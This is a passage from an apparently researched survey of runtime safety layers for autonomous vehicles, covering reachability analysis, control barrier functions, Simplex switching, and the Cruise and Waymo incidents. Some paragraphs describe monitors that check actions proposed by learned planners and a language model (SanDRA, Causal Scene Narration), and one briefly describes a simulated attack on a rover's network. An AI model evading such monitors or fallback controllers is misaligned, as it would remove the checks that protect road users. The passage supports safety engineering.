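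In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later wrote that existing verification methods were too slow for systems that replan 20 times a second or more, and that many offered no alternative when a path failed the check.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published their solution in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. In the Technical University of Munich's statement *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, Althoff says that simulations showed no loss of driving performance and that the module prevented accidents. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), gives the most detailed figures on the technique. Pek aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car causes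 no accident as long as everyone else moves lawfully.

Pek ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series on a fenced test track, and the car stayed safe in all of them, even when its planner ignored obstacles at random. To find out how often the check would interfere in ordinary traffic, he recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich during the afternoon commute. A person drove, and the check ran on the recordings afterwards. The proposed path was the one the car would follow if the driver's current steering and acceleration stayed constant for six seconds. The check also placed imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' view, in case someone was approaching from outside it.

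Pek analysed the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. Of 6,157 checks, 101 (1.64 per cent) failed. He judged 47 of these rejections justified: the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26, the measurements were too uncertain in 18, and a pedestrian had suddenly entered the lane in 3. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33, the software, which did not yet include right-of-way rules, predicted that other vehicles would turn across the car's path. The optimisation program failed in 14 cases for reasons Pek could not find. The remaining 7 came from a single incident in which a vehicle left the mapped road for a parking area, so the software could no longer determine which directions were lawful for that vehicle.

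The data only partly support Pek's conclusion that the method does not make a car overly conservative. Several failed checks can belong to one incident, so the car would have braked unnecessarily far fewer than 54 times, and right-of-way rules should remove many of those interventions. But the software never controlled the car on these drives, so the reaction of following traffic was not tested. The proposed paths also came from an attentive human, and those from a machine-learned driver might fail the check more or less often.

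Prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning the fallback took 16.1. The total of 36.2 milliseconds fits within the 50 available at 20 cycles a second, but an average does not guarantee that every check will finish on time. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that the amount of computation varies greatly with the number of road users nearby. Their method first produces a quick answer from a coarse, cautious model, then refines the model if time remains, which may turn a rejection into an acceptance.

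### Correcting a command

A control barrier function works on the command that the car is about to carry out. Engineers define a function h of the current state, such as positions and speeds, so that h is positive when the car has a margin of safety and zero at the limit. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain, the car stays within the limit if every command satisfies

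dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. When it reaches zero, it must not shrink at all. If α(h) is simply k·h, with k a positive constant, the margin can decay no faster than exponentially and therefore never becomes negative.

For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ·v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v the car's own speed and τ the minimum time gap. D changes at the rate v_l − v, where v_l is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and v changes at the rate of the commanded acceleration u. Substituting these into the inequality gives a ceiling on acceleration:

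u ≤ (v_l − v + k·h)/τ

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, with τ = 1.5 seconds and k = 0.5 per second. The margin h is 40 − 30 = 10 metres, and the ceiling is (−5 + 5)/1.5 = 0. If the learned driver proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter reduces the command to zero, but it passes a command for gentle braking unchanged. With k = 1 the ceiling would be 3.3 m/s², and the filter would allow the proposed acceleration. With k = 0.2 the ceiling would be −2 m/s², and the filter would impose braking of at least 2 m/s².

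When a command includes both steering and acceleration, many corrections may satisfy the inequality. A small optimisation program then chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one. This changes the learned driver's command only as much as the safety condition requires, whereas a checker that can only accept or reject would discard the whole command.

The method fails if the car cannot carry out the correction. If the vehicle ahead in the example is standing still, the ceiling becomes (−20 + 5)/1.5 = −10 m/s², which is harder braking than many cars can achieve. The simple formula is therefore not a valid barrier function for a car with limited brakes. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy similar to the stored fallback in reachability analysis. Engineers choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the smallest margin the car would have at any point during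 it. As long as h is not negative, the emergency manoeuvre is always a permitted command. However, the program has to simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how small changes in the current state would affect it, which becomes difficult when the state contains many variables.

### What the guarantees assume

All three methods prove a conditional statement, and the conditions concern things that the checker cannot control.

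| Method | Other road users | Road grip | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | brake no harder than b_max and do not reverse | lets the car brake at b_min | gaps and speeds are correct |
| Reachable sets | stay within the movements that engineers modelled, often only the lawful ones | lets the car follow the fallback path | true positions and speeds lie within the error margins |
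| Control barrier functions | move as the formula for dh/dt predicts | gives commands their predicted effect | the state used to calculate h is correct |

Poor grip matters most when it affects the cars differently. The 22-metre example assumes that the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². If its worn tyres manage only 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 44 km/h. On uniform ice that limits both cars to 2 m/s², the formula requires only 20.5 metres, so 22 metres would be just enough. That gap would be far too short if the front car hit something and stopped at once.

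Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the vehicle ahead in the cruise-control example is 36 metres away but measured at 40, the true margin is 6 metres and the car should brake at 1.3 m/s², but the filter allows it to keep its speed. Ames and colleagues note that a barrier function also pushes the car back towards the safe region after noise or a modelling error has taken it outside. This makes small errors less serious, but the proof no longer rules out a collision while the car is outside that region. Engineers can add a margin to allow for known errors, but this doesn't help if perception leaves an object out of the list.

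### Whether worst-case assumptions make a car too timid

Critics object that a car that prepares for everything others might do will hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that driving becomes impossible if the driver must consider the extreme worst case. They give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, which would satisfy a strict idea of care but block traffic.

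In reachability analysis, a more comfortable fallback leads to more rejected manoeuvres, because the checker has to predict other road users for the whole stop and their possible positions spread rapidly over that time. A car at 14 m/s stops in 1.75 seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², but needs 7 seconds at a gentle 2 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses fallback braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise. The car will rarely need its fallback, so a rougher stop may be acceptable in exchange for fewer interventions.

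Simulated races between small-scale cars show how much a filter can hold a car back. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) ran 1,000 races with each of several filters. A filter designed only to avoid collisions kept the car safe in 98.2 per cent of races, but the car averaged one overtake per race and often stayed stuck behind a slower opponent. With a filter that also aimed to get ahead and stay there, the car was safe in 98.0 per cent of races and averaged 9.63 overtakes. The first filter's timidity therefore came largely from its objective, and safety did not require it. Adding a goal to a filter can also make it much less safe. Another filter pursued both goals but did not require the car to keep its lead, and it was safe in only 56.8 per cent of races. Racing rewards overtaking far more than city driving does, and these races do not show how much a filter would hold a car back in ordinary traffic.

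Excessive caution can also come from errors in calculating which states are safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) distinguishes "false safe" errors, where a filter treats a dangerous state as safe, from "false unsafe" errors, where it intervenes without need. In trials on a course of gates, a method with 5.89 per cent false-unsafe errors cleared 85.0 gates on average and one with 0.21 per cent cleared 88.0, though the ranges overlap. The overview treats false-unsafe errors as reducing performance but not safety. That may hold on an otherwise empty course, but on a road needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

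Defenders of these methods reply that a checker can assume that others behave lawfully, as Pek does, or reasonably, as RSS does, rather than prepare for every physically possible movement. Pek's Munich results suggest that this helps, since missing right-of-way rules caused most of the false alarms. Defenders add that only the fallback has to cope with the worst case. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) lets the car follow an optimistic plan as long as a safe fallback exists for everything that road users hidden from view could do within the traffic rules. The car can then approach a blind corner at a moderate speed without stopping for a cyclist who is unlikely to be there.

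A guarantee that assumes lawful behaviour doesn't cover people who break the law. Such people are common, and the driver in Pek's study repeatedly kept too short a distance. If one of them causes a collision, the autonomous car is not to blame, but its passengers may still be hurt. The car could react once it sees someone breaking a rule, for example by dropping the assumption for that driver, but by then a safe stop may no longer be possible.

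*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) narrows the assumptions about other drivers by observing them instead of relying on traffic law. Its planner learns from a driver's recent behaviour which accelerations and steering movements to expect, and calculates reachable sets from those. The set is smaller for a steady driver than for a nervous one. The proof holds only while the driver's movements stay within what the planner has learned, so it doesn't cover a steady driver who suddenly swerves, as someone about to have an accident may do.

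### Checks around learned planners

Recent work puts rules around learned planners and measures what changes.

*Mosaic* isolates the effect of a checker most clearly. Its combination of the learned FlowDrive\* and the rule-based PDM-Closed rejects any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, then chooses the higher-scoring of the remaining proposals. On Val14 with reactive traffic, the combination caused 40 at-fault collisions without the check and 16 with it. Each original planner, using its own weaker check, caused 25. The check also raised the combination's closed-loop score from 92.82 to 94.18, so rejecting dangerous paths did not reduce progress overall.

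Having two planners helps explain why. At least one proposal failed the check in 0.70 per cent of time steps, but the other planner usually offered an acceptable path. Both proposals failed in only 0.12 per cent of time steps, and the car braked in an emergency only in those cases. The check is much weaker than reachability analysis because it assumes that everyone keeps a constant velocity. *Mosaic* attributes four of the 16 remaining collisions to that forecast and to noisy perception data, ten to flaws in the benchmark that no planner could overcome, and two to the benchmark's wrong assignment of fault. If that assessment is right, a better check could prevent only a few more collisions on this benchmark.

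A check can also be added to a planner that works from sensor data. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adjusts the path from a learned end-to-end planner and tests whether the car's outline would overlap an obstacle. On 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the share of the route that the car completed rose by 15.83 percentage points. Because the car travelled further, the collision rate fell more sharply, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. In a smaller comparison, removing the overlap test raised collisions from 10 to 17 with almost no change in distance. Removing the part of the method that rewards progress reduced collisions, but the car travelled a much shorter distance. Even with the full method, the car still had a collision about every 180 metres, so the planner remained unsafe.

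Barrier functions can produce much more striking results. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests its filter on a deliberately undertrained learned driver. In four simulated traffic scenarios, each run five times for 30 seconds, the driver caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. The simulation satisfies the proof's assumptions far better than a road would, so this result mainly confirms that the filter works as its mathematics predicts.

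Developers can also use a filter during training to prevent the collisions a learned driver would otherwise have while it improves. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) retrained unsafe drivers on unfamiliar simulated maps. Only filters that always kept an emergency manoeuvre available prevented collisions in all 20 training runs. With the paper's own barrier-function filter, the share of commands that needed correction fell from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent after training. Traffic flow rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles a second, so the drivers had not become safe by stopping. A learned driver trained with a filter may therefore need less correction on the road. The retrained drivers were also safe without the filter, although other drivers trained this way might come to rely on it.

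*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving actions proposed by a large language model. The model receives a written description of the scene and ranks its three preferred actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". A program translates each action into a logical formula and calculates which positions the car could reach while satisfying it and avoiding other road users. If no positions remain, the action cannot be carried out safely, and the program checks the next one. In one German street scene, GPT-4o was told to drive faster and first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane. This failed because the car would have run out of free positions behind the vehicle ahead after 2.4 seconds. The second proposal, changing lanes at a constant speed, also failed, but slowing down in the current lane passed.

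Adding traffic law to that scene ruled out even the third action. German law requires drivers to keep a gap that lets them stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and Lin and colleagues express this with a formula much like the one in RSS. The law also forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The car was already going too fast to satisfy both rules, so it had to use its fallback and stop.

Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the model's three proposals was safe in an average of 99.8 per cent of cases. The test was easier to pass because Lin and colleagues checked safety only against the recorded movements of other road users, not everything they might have done. They also left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded drivers broke them. The program slightly overestimates the set of positions the car can reach, so finding no positions proves that an action is unsafe,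 but finding some does not prove that a drivable path exists. A planner still has to find a path among those positions, and the car uses the stored fallback if the planner fails.

A safety layer can prevent a collision and still leave the car unable to complete its trip. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) made the learned driver in a simulator miss an obstacle in its lane. Without a safety layer, the learned driver always hit the obstacle. The safety layer braked, but none of the designs tested in that simulator finished the route, because the learned driver still had no information about why the car had stopped and never planned a way around. In a separate nuPlan test, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position to the planner early enough for it to replan, and the car completed a significant share of its routes.

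Checks on distances and speeds cannot detect a manoeuvre that is physically safe but wrong. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) criticises RSS, barrier functions and similar methods for this when they supervise vision-language-action models. Such a model may misread an instruction and turn left instead of right, or respond to an object that does not exist. If the road to the left is clear, the wrong turn passes these checks. *Causal Scene Narration* adds a monitor that compares the car's direction with its instructions and detects when the car has stopped making progress.

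## How control passes to the trusted core

When a checker rejects a proposed manoeuvre, another controller has to take over while the car can still avoid the danger. Many designs for this takeover follow the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Simplex's original purpose was to let engineers test new control software on safety-critical machines and update software while a machine was running.

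The best-known statement of Simplex is *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001), which proposes making software reliable by relying on a second program that is much simpler than the first. Sha questions the common belief that diversity makes a system robust, which rests on the idea that teams who write the same program separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

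A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller, which in an automated car is the learned driver, controls the machine under normal conditions. A simple, verified controller serves as the fallback. A decision module, also verified, monitors the state of the machine and switches between the two controllers. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

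*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's own, gives a system's reliability, the probability that it works as specified for a time t, as R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. A complex controller that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 hours, compared with 99 per cent for a simple one that fails a tenth as often. But the simple controller helps only if it takes over before the complex one has done damage.

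A trusted program can easily take over when an output can be checked before it is used. For example, a fast, unverified program can sort a list, and a short check can confirm that the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow, verified program sorts the list again, so nobody uses the wrong version. A steering command can't be redone this way. Whether it is right depends on where the car is and what happens next, and the car has already moved by the time that is known.

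### The recoverable region

Simplex therefore checks the state of the machine. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable region is a smaller set of states from which the fallback controller can take over and keep the machine within that set. A car five metres from a wall at 50 km/h is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

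For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge of the region is the stopping distance, vt + v²/2b, where b is now the braking rate. In the earlier example (14 m/s, a delay of half a second and braking of 7 m/s²), this distance was 21 metres.

The decision module must switch before the car gets there, because it checks the car only once per control cycle. Suppose a cycle lasts T and the learned driver can accelerate at up to a. Before the next check, the car may cover vT + aT²/2 and reach a speed of v + aT. It must still be recoverable at that point, so the module can leave the learned driver in control only if the distance D to the obstacle satisfies

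D ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)t + (v + aT)²/2b

With a cycle of a tenth of a second and a = 2 m/s², the limit is 22.9 metres. A module that waited for the car to cross the edge might find the car at 21.1 metres and allow the learned driver one more cycle. At the next check, the car could be 19.7 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 14.2 m/s. Even with the fallback controller braking as designed, the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 km/h. Less frequent checks need a larger margin. If the module checks every half second, it has to switch at 30.8 metres, almost 10 metres before the edge.

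Designers can add this margin in two ways. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes shrinking the region by the greatest change possible in one time step, as the formula above does. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead describes predicting the next state from the command that the high-performance controller has proposed. If the learned driver in the example is already braking at 3 m/s², it can keep control until 21.6 metres. The prediction avoids some unnecessary takeovers but requires an accurate model of how the car responds to the command.

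### When the learned driver can have control back

If the module returned control as soon as the car was back inside the region, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. The fault that caused the first switch could still be present and make the learned driver steer towards the edge again. Fast switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller works well alone.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* prevents rapid switching between controllers with a dwell time, a period for which the fallback controller must keep control so that the machine can settle. A more flexible version sets only the average time between switches, which permits an occasional quick change. Another solution is to have the fallback controller take over at an outer boundary and give control back only after bringing the machine inside a much smaller inner region.

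Both conditions test the state of the machine but not the learned driver. A car that has stopped in front of an obstacle its learned driver cannot detect is stable, but if the module then returns control, the learned driver will try to drive into the obstacle again. For a car, the rule for returning control must therefore also require some evidence that the original fault is gone, or a person's confirmation that it is.

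### Finding the region in advance or while driving

Traffic is too varied for one formula to describe the whole region. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* explains that designers have usually worked out the switching rule in advance, through optimisation or an analysis of reachable states. Its design instead calculates the reachable states over a short time horizon while the vehicle is driving.

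*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the two approaches. A region that engineers calculate in advance needs little computing power on board, but it is conservative because it has to hold in every condition they allow for. In the braking example, a region designed for a wet road with braking of 4 m/s² has its edge at 31.5 metres, so on a dry road the fallback controller would take over about 10 metres earlier than necessary. Online reachability can use the current conditions but needs much more computation. Some designs combine the two by storing a region and starting a reachability calculation only when the predicted next state falls outside it.

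In its classic form, Simplex requires a proof about the fallback controller. Black-box variants, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* also describes, check particular sequences of commands while the machine is running. If a check does not finish in time, the machine follows a safe sequence it stored earlier. Pek's stored fallback paths work similarly. Engineers then need to trust only the check and its model of the vehicle and surroundings, so a complicated program can plan the fallback.

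A car also contains several controllers that affect one another, such as those for speed and steering. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives components their own switching rules, derived from each component's assumptions about its environment. Assume-guarantee contracts connect these rules so that together they support a guarantee for the whole system.

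### Protecting the core from the learned driver

These guarantees require the decision module and the fallback controller to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module and both controllers run on one operating system and it crashes, the machine loses the fallback controller as well as the complex one.

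This is more likely to matter with neural networks, because they usually run on large software frameworks and general-purpose operating systems such as Linux. These are hard to secure, and their response times vary. Engineers can put the learned driver on a separate computer, but that adds weight, cost and power consumption. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* keeps everything on one chip and separates the parts with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each.

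The network runs in a "rich" domain under Linux. The decision module and the fallback controller run in a "safe" domain, which also controls the motors, so the network can only send its commands as requests. In the first experiment, the module also checks that the network's latest command is new. If the network is late, the module switches to the fallback controller, as it would for a dangerous state.

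That experiment used a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm must keep upright. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change. The designers approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, and used an optimisation program to find the matrix P that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx serves as an index of instability. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back only when it has fallen below 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network moved it towards instability, the fallback controller brought it back, and the network resumed control.

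The designers left out the one-cycle prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, since one bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check, but they report that this never happened in their tests. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable state inside. This is good experimental evidence, but it is weaker than the proof the architecture is supposed to provide.

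In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A longer delay would trigger the fallback controller, interrupting the network but not necessarily causing a failure. The network had only 769 parameters, so we can infer little from these measurements about a learned driver with billions.

The second experiment used a small rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The designers had no equations that covered all the dangers the rover might meet, so they replaced the ellipsoid with three zones based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safe domain limited the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person confirmed that the network could drive again. A laser scanner measured the distances, without a camera or neural network.

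When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, the designers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more but finished the course, because the safe domain reduced its speed near the walls.

The designers set the zones by experiment because the rover slid on the smooth floor, and they tested the front zones at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor only two metres wide. They justified this partly by assuming that the network never commands more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack broke that assumption. The rover did not crash, but one successful run is not much evidence that the side zones are large enough for a faulty network.

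The hypervisor separates programs, but both domains depend on the same chip, so a hardware failure could disable the learned driver and its replacement together.

### Where the car goes after the switch

The pendulum's safe state is upright, and the rover can stop anywhere in an empty corridor. A car on a public road has no state that is safe regardless of its surroundings.

The mildest intervention is a correction. The trusted core limits the car's speed or adjusts a command, as the rover's outer zones and control barrier functions do, and the learned driver continues the trip. If that is not enough, the car has to stop. It can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes, but it may then block traffic or be hit from behind. A roadside stop is usually better, but the car must find a suitable place and keep steering and detecting other road users until it has stopped.

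Engineers call a system fail-safe if it moves to a safe state when something breaks, and fail-operational if it can continue its task after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance. An aircraft has to keep operating until it lands. A car has to keep operating only long enough to reach the roadside, but this may still require a second computer, power supply and set of sensors.

A filing by Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, includes the scale it used for these decisions. The company classified malfunctions into five "degraded states" according to what the car could still do.

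| State | Remaining capability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | full | keep working until the end of the shift |
| DS2 | full, but a safety system has a tolerable fault | finish the trip, with stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| DS3 | at risk | pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | partial loss of the primary driving system | slow gradually under the secondary system and steer clear of places such as junctions |
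| DS5 | total loss of the primary driving system | stop quickly in the lane |

On this scale, a more serious malfunction unavoidably leaves the car less choice about where it stops, even though it makes a good stopping place more important.

The SAE classification calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns against taking the name literally, because the term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Koopman's example is a Cruise car that injured someone while manoeuvring to reach this condition.

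### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her.

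The vehicle stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the cause for Cruise. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian and stay where it was. After a side impact, which counted as less severe, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. The software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to decide which type of impact had happened. But she was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which extended towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

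The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this mistake should not have made it move. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software calculated that it had to go farther. The car stopped only because her body held back one of the wheels, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent concludes that the root cause of the second movement was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, which makes this mainly a perception failure, with the map error contributing. Koopman puts more weight on the rule that allowed the car to move. The software had information that it had probably hit a person and then lost track of her, and he thinks the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds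 of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then.

Koopman's diagnosis is more useful for designers. Sensors have a poor view underneath a car, so perception is likely to be poor just after a collision, and maps will always contain some errors. A rule that the car stay still until someone had checked would have prevented the dragging despite both mistakes. The handover to humans also failed because the procedure did not give them time to act.

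The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in its lane. The car sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human would probably not have avoided her. Koopman replies that the car had earlier warnings. While she was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would have left the lane before it arrived. Its software also tracked both her and the Nissan, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

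A reachability check might have helped here. If it had allowed for the woman turning back into the car's lane, the car would have had to slow down while it could still stop in time, whatever the Nissan did. But the same check would slow the car whenever a pedestrian stood beside its lane, which happens constantly in a city.

Two simple mechanisms worked during the crash. The car had classified the woman only intermittently in the last second, but it braked because something occupied the space ahead, which did not require classifying her. The malfunction check ended the dragging, although nobody had designed it to detect a person under the car. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, and Cruise's own records list none. The components worked as specified, but the specification did not cover the situation, so a proof that the software implemented its rules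 correctly would not have prevented the dragging.

On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars, accusing it of failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars so quick to leave the lane because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticized for stopping in traffic. Two years later, robotaxis stopped in traffic on a much larger scale in San Francisco.

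On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several of the cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

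According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then takes its turn. On the day of the power failure, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junction signals. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes, and the failure caused so many requests at once that a backlog developed. Waymo says the delayed answers added to the congestion. It had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

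A small shortage of staff can create a long wait. Suppose 20 people can together answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and the same team may have little to do. A power failure puts hundreds of cars in difficulty at once, so an average day is a poor guide to how many people are needed.

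The rule for dark signals was sound, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to recognise them. The main failure was in the handover to remote staff. But Waymo has an interest in this explanation, and its account omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, January 2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed how many cars had stalled.

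At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The two figures may count different things, since one car can stop several times. The cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, but this is not a failure rate, because ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops.

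Waymo eventually suspended its service and told cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in stages. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them.

Some of the stationary cars blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society comments that remote staff may have to clear such a jam by freeing cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Safety calculations for a minimal risk manoeuvre usually treat cars this way too. They test whether one car can stop without a collision, and each of several hundred cars may pass that test even if together they close a street.

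### When a stopped car blocks an ambulance

The most serious consequence of these stops is interference with emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power failure and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At the hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, described video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

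Koopman writes that Cruise's cars had obstructed emergency crews many times before the October 2023 crash. That August, one had collided with a fire engine, and the state had asked the company to reduce its operations.

A 40-minute delay would not violate any of the safety conditions in RSS, reachability analysis or barrier functions. The stopped car has hit nobody and remains in its recoverable region, even though the delay harms a patient several streets away. Designers could require cars to clear a path for emergency vehicles, but a car can do so only if it can still move safely. This is a reason to build fail-operational designs and to give people at the scene a quick way to move a stranded car. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles and will update that training.

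Waymo is also giving its cars more information about power failures so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should reduce requests for confirmation. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, whatever the public pressure to clear the road. These approaches are compatible because a car at a dark traffic light has a known rule to follow and can usually detect whether the junction is clear. After a collision, it may be unable to locate the injured person, and any movement could make the injuries worse.

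Both cars still need a rule for what to do if nobody answers. The car could wait for a set time, then move slowly to the roadside if its sensors detect a clear path. That rule would have suited many of the Waymo cars, but it could have been disastrous for the Cruise car, whose software had lost track of the woman underneath it.

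## How the learned part is given a deadline

A car's neural networks can produce their output too late, so the trusted core needs a rule for that case. If the core hands over to a fallback controller, as in Simplex, the car loses the network's partial result. Savvy, an architecture by Shoker and colleagues, is meant to keep that result by adjusting the learned modules to produce the best result they can in the time available, even if it is vague. Its designers call this "time-aware predictive quality degradation".

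### One event in Savvy

Suppose an elephant is standing in the road. A preliminary sensing module, which may use any of the car's sensors, detects that something is ahead and estimates roughly how long the car has to respond. It passes both to the rule-based supervisor, Savvy's trusted core. The supervisor receives all the sensor readings and sends all the commands to the brakes and steering, so the learned modules never control the car directly.

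The supervisor then sets two time limits. The "time to event" is the limit for the learned modules to deliver their results. The "time to hazard" is the limit for completing the whole response if the car is to stay safe. The supervisor divides the available time among the modules for sensing, planning and acting, either evenly or according to the situation.

Each module has a dynamic part and a static part. The dynamic part is a network with an adjustable amount of computation, and a separate program predicts which setting will finish in time. The network may recognize an elephant when it has plenty of time, but may identify it only as "an animal" or "an obstacle" when it has less. The static part is a rule that engineers wrote in advance. If the timer expires before the network has finished, the supervisor carries out the action set by that rule, such as braking.

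The right fixed action depends on the manoeuvre. In the illustrative list by Shoker and colleagues, a car brakes if it is about to cross a junction and has no information from other vehicles or roadside equipment. If it lacks that information before overtaking, it continues, presumably behind the slower vehicle.

The order of the two time limits is unclear. Shoker and colleagues write them as an interval that begins with the time to hazard and ends with the time to event, and the published workshop version, *WIP* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024), prints the same order. But the workflow makes sense only if the time to event comes first, because the supervisor needs time to brake after the learned modules miss their deadline. The time to hazard is also used both for the moment when the timer starts the fixed action and for the deadline for completing that action. A car that starts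 braking when it should already have stopped will hit the obstacle, so a working version would need separate times for starting and finishing.

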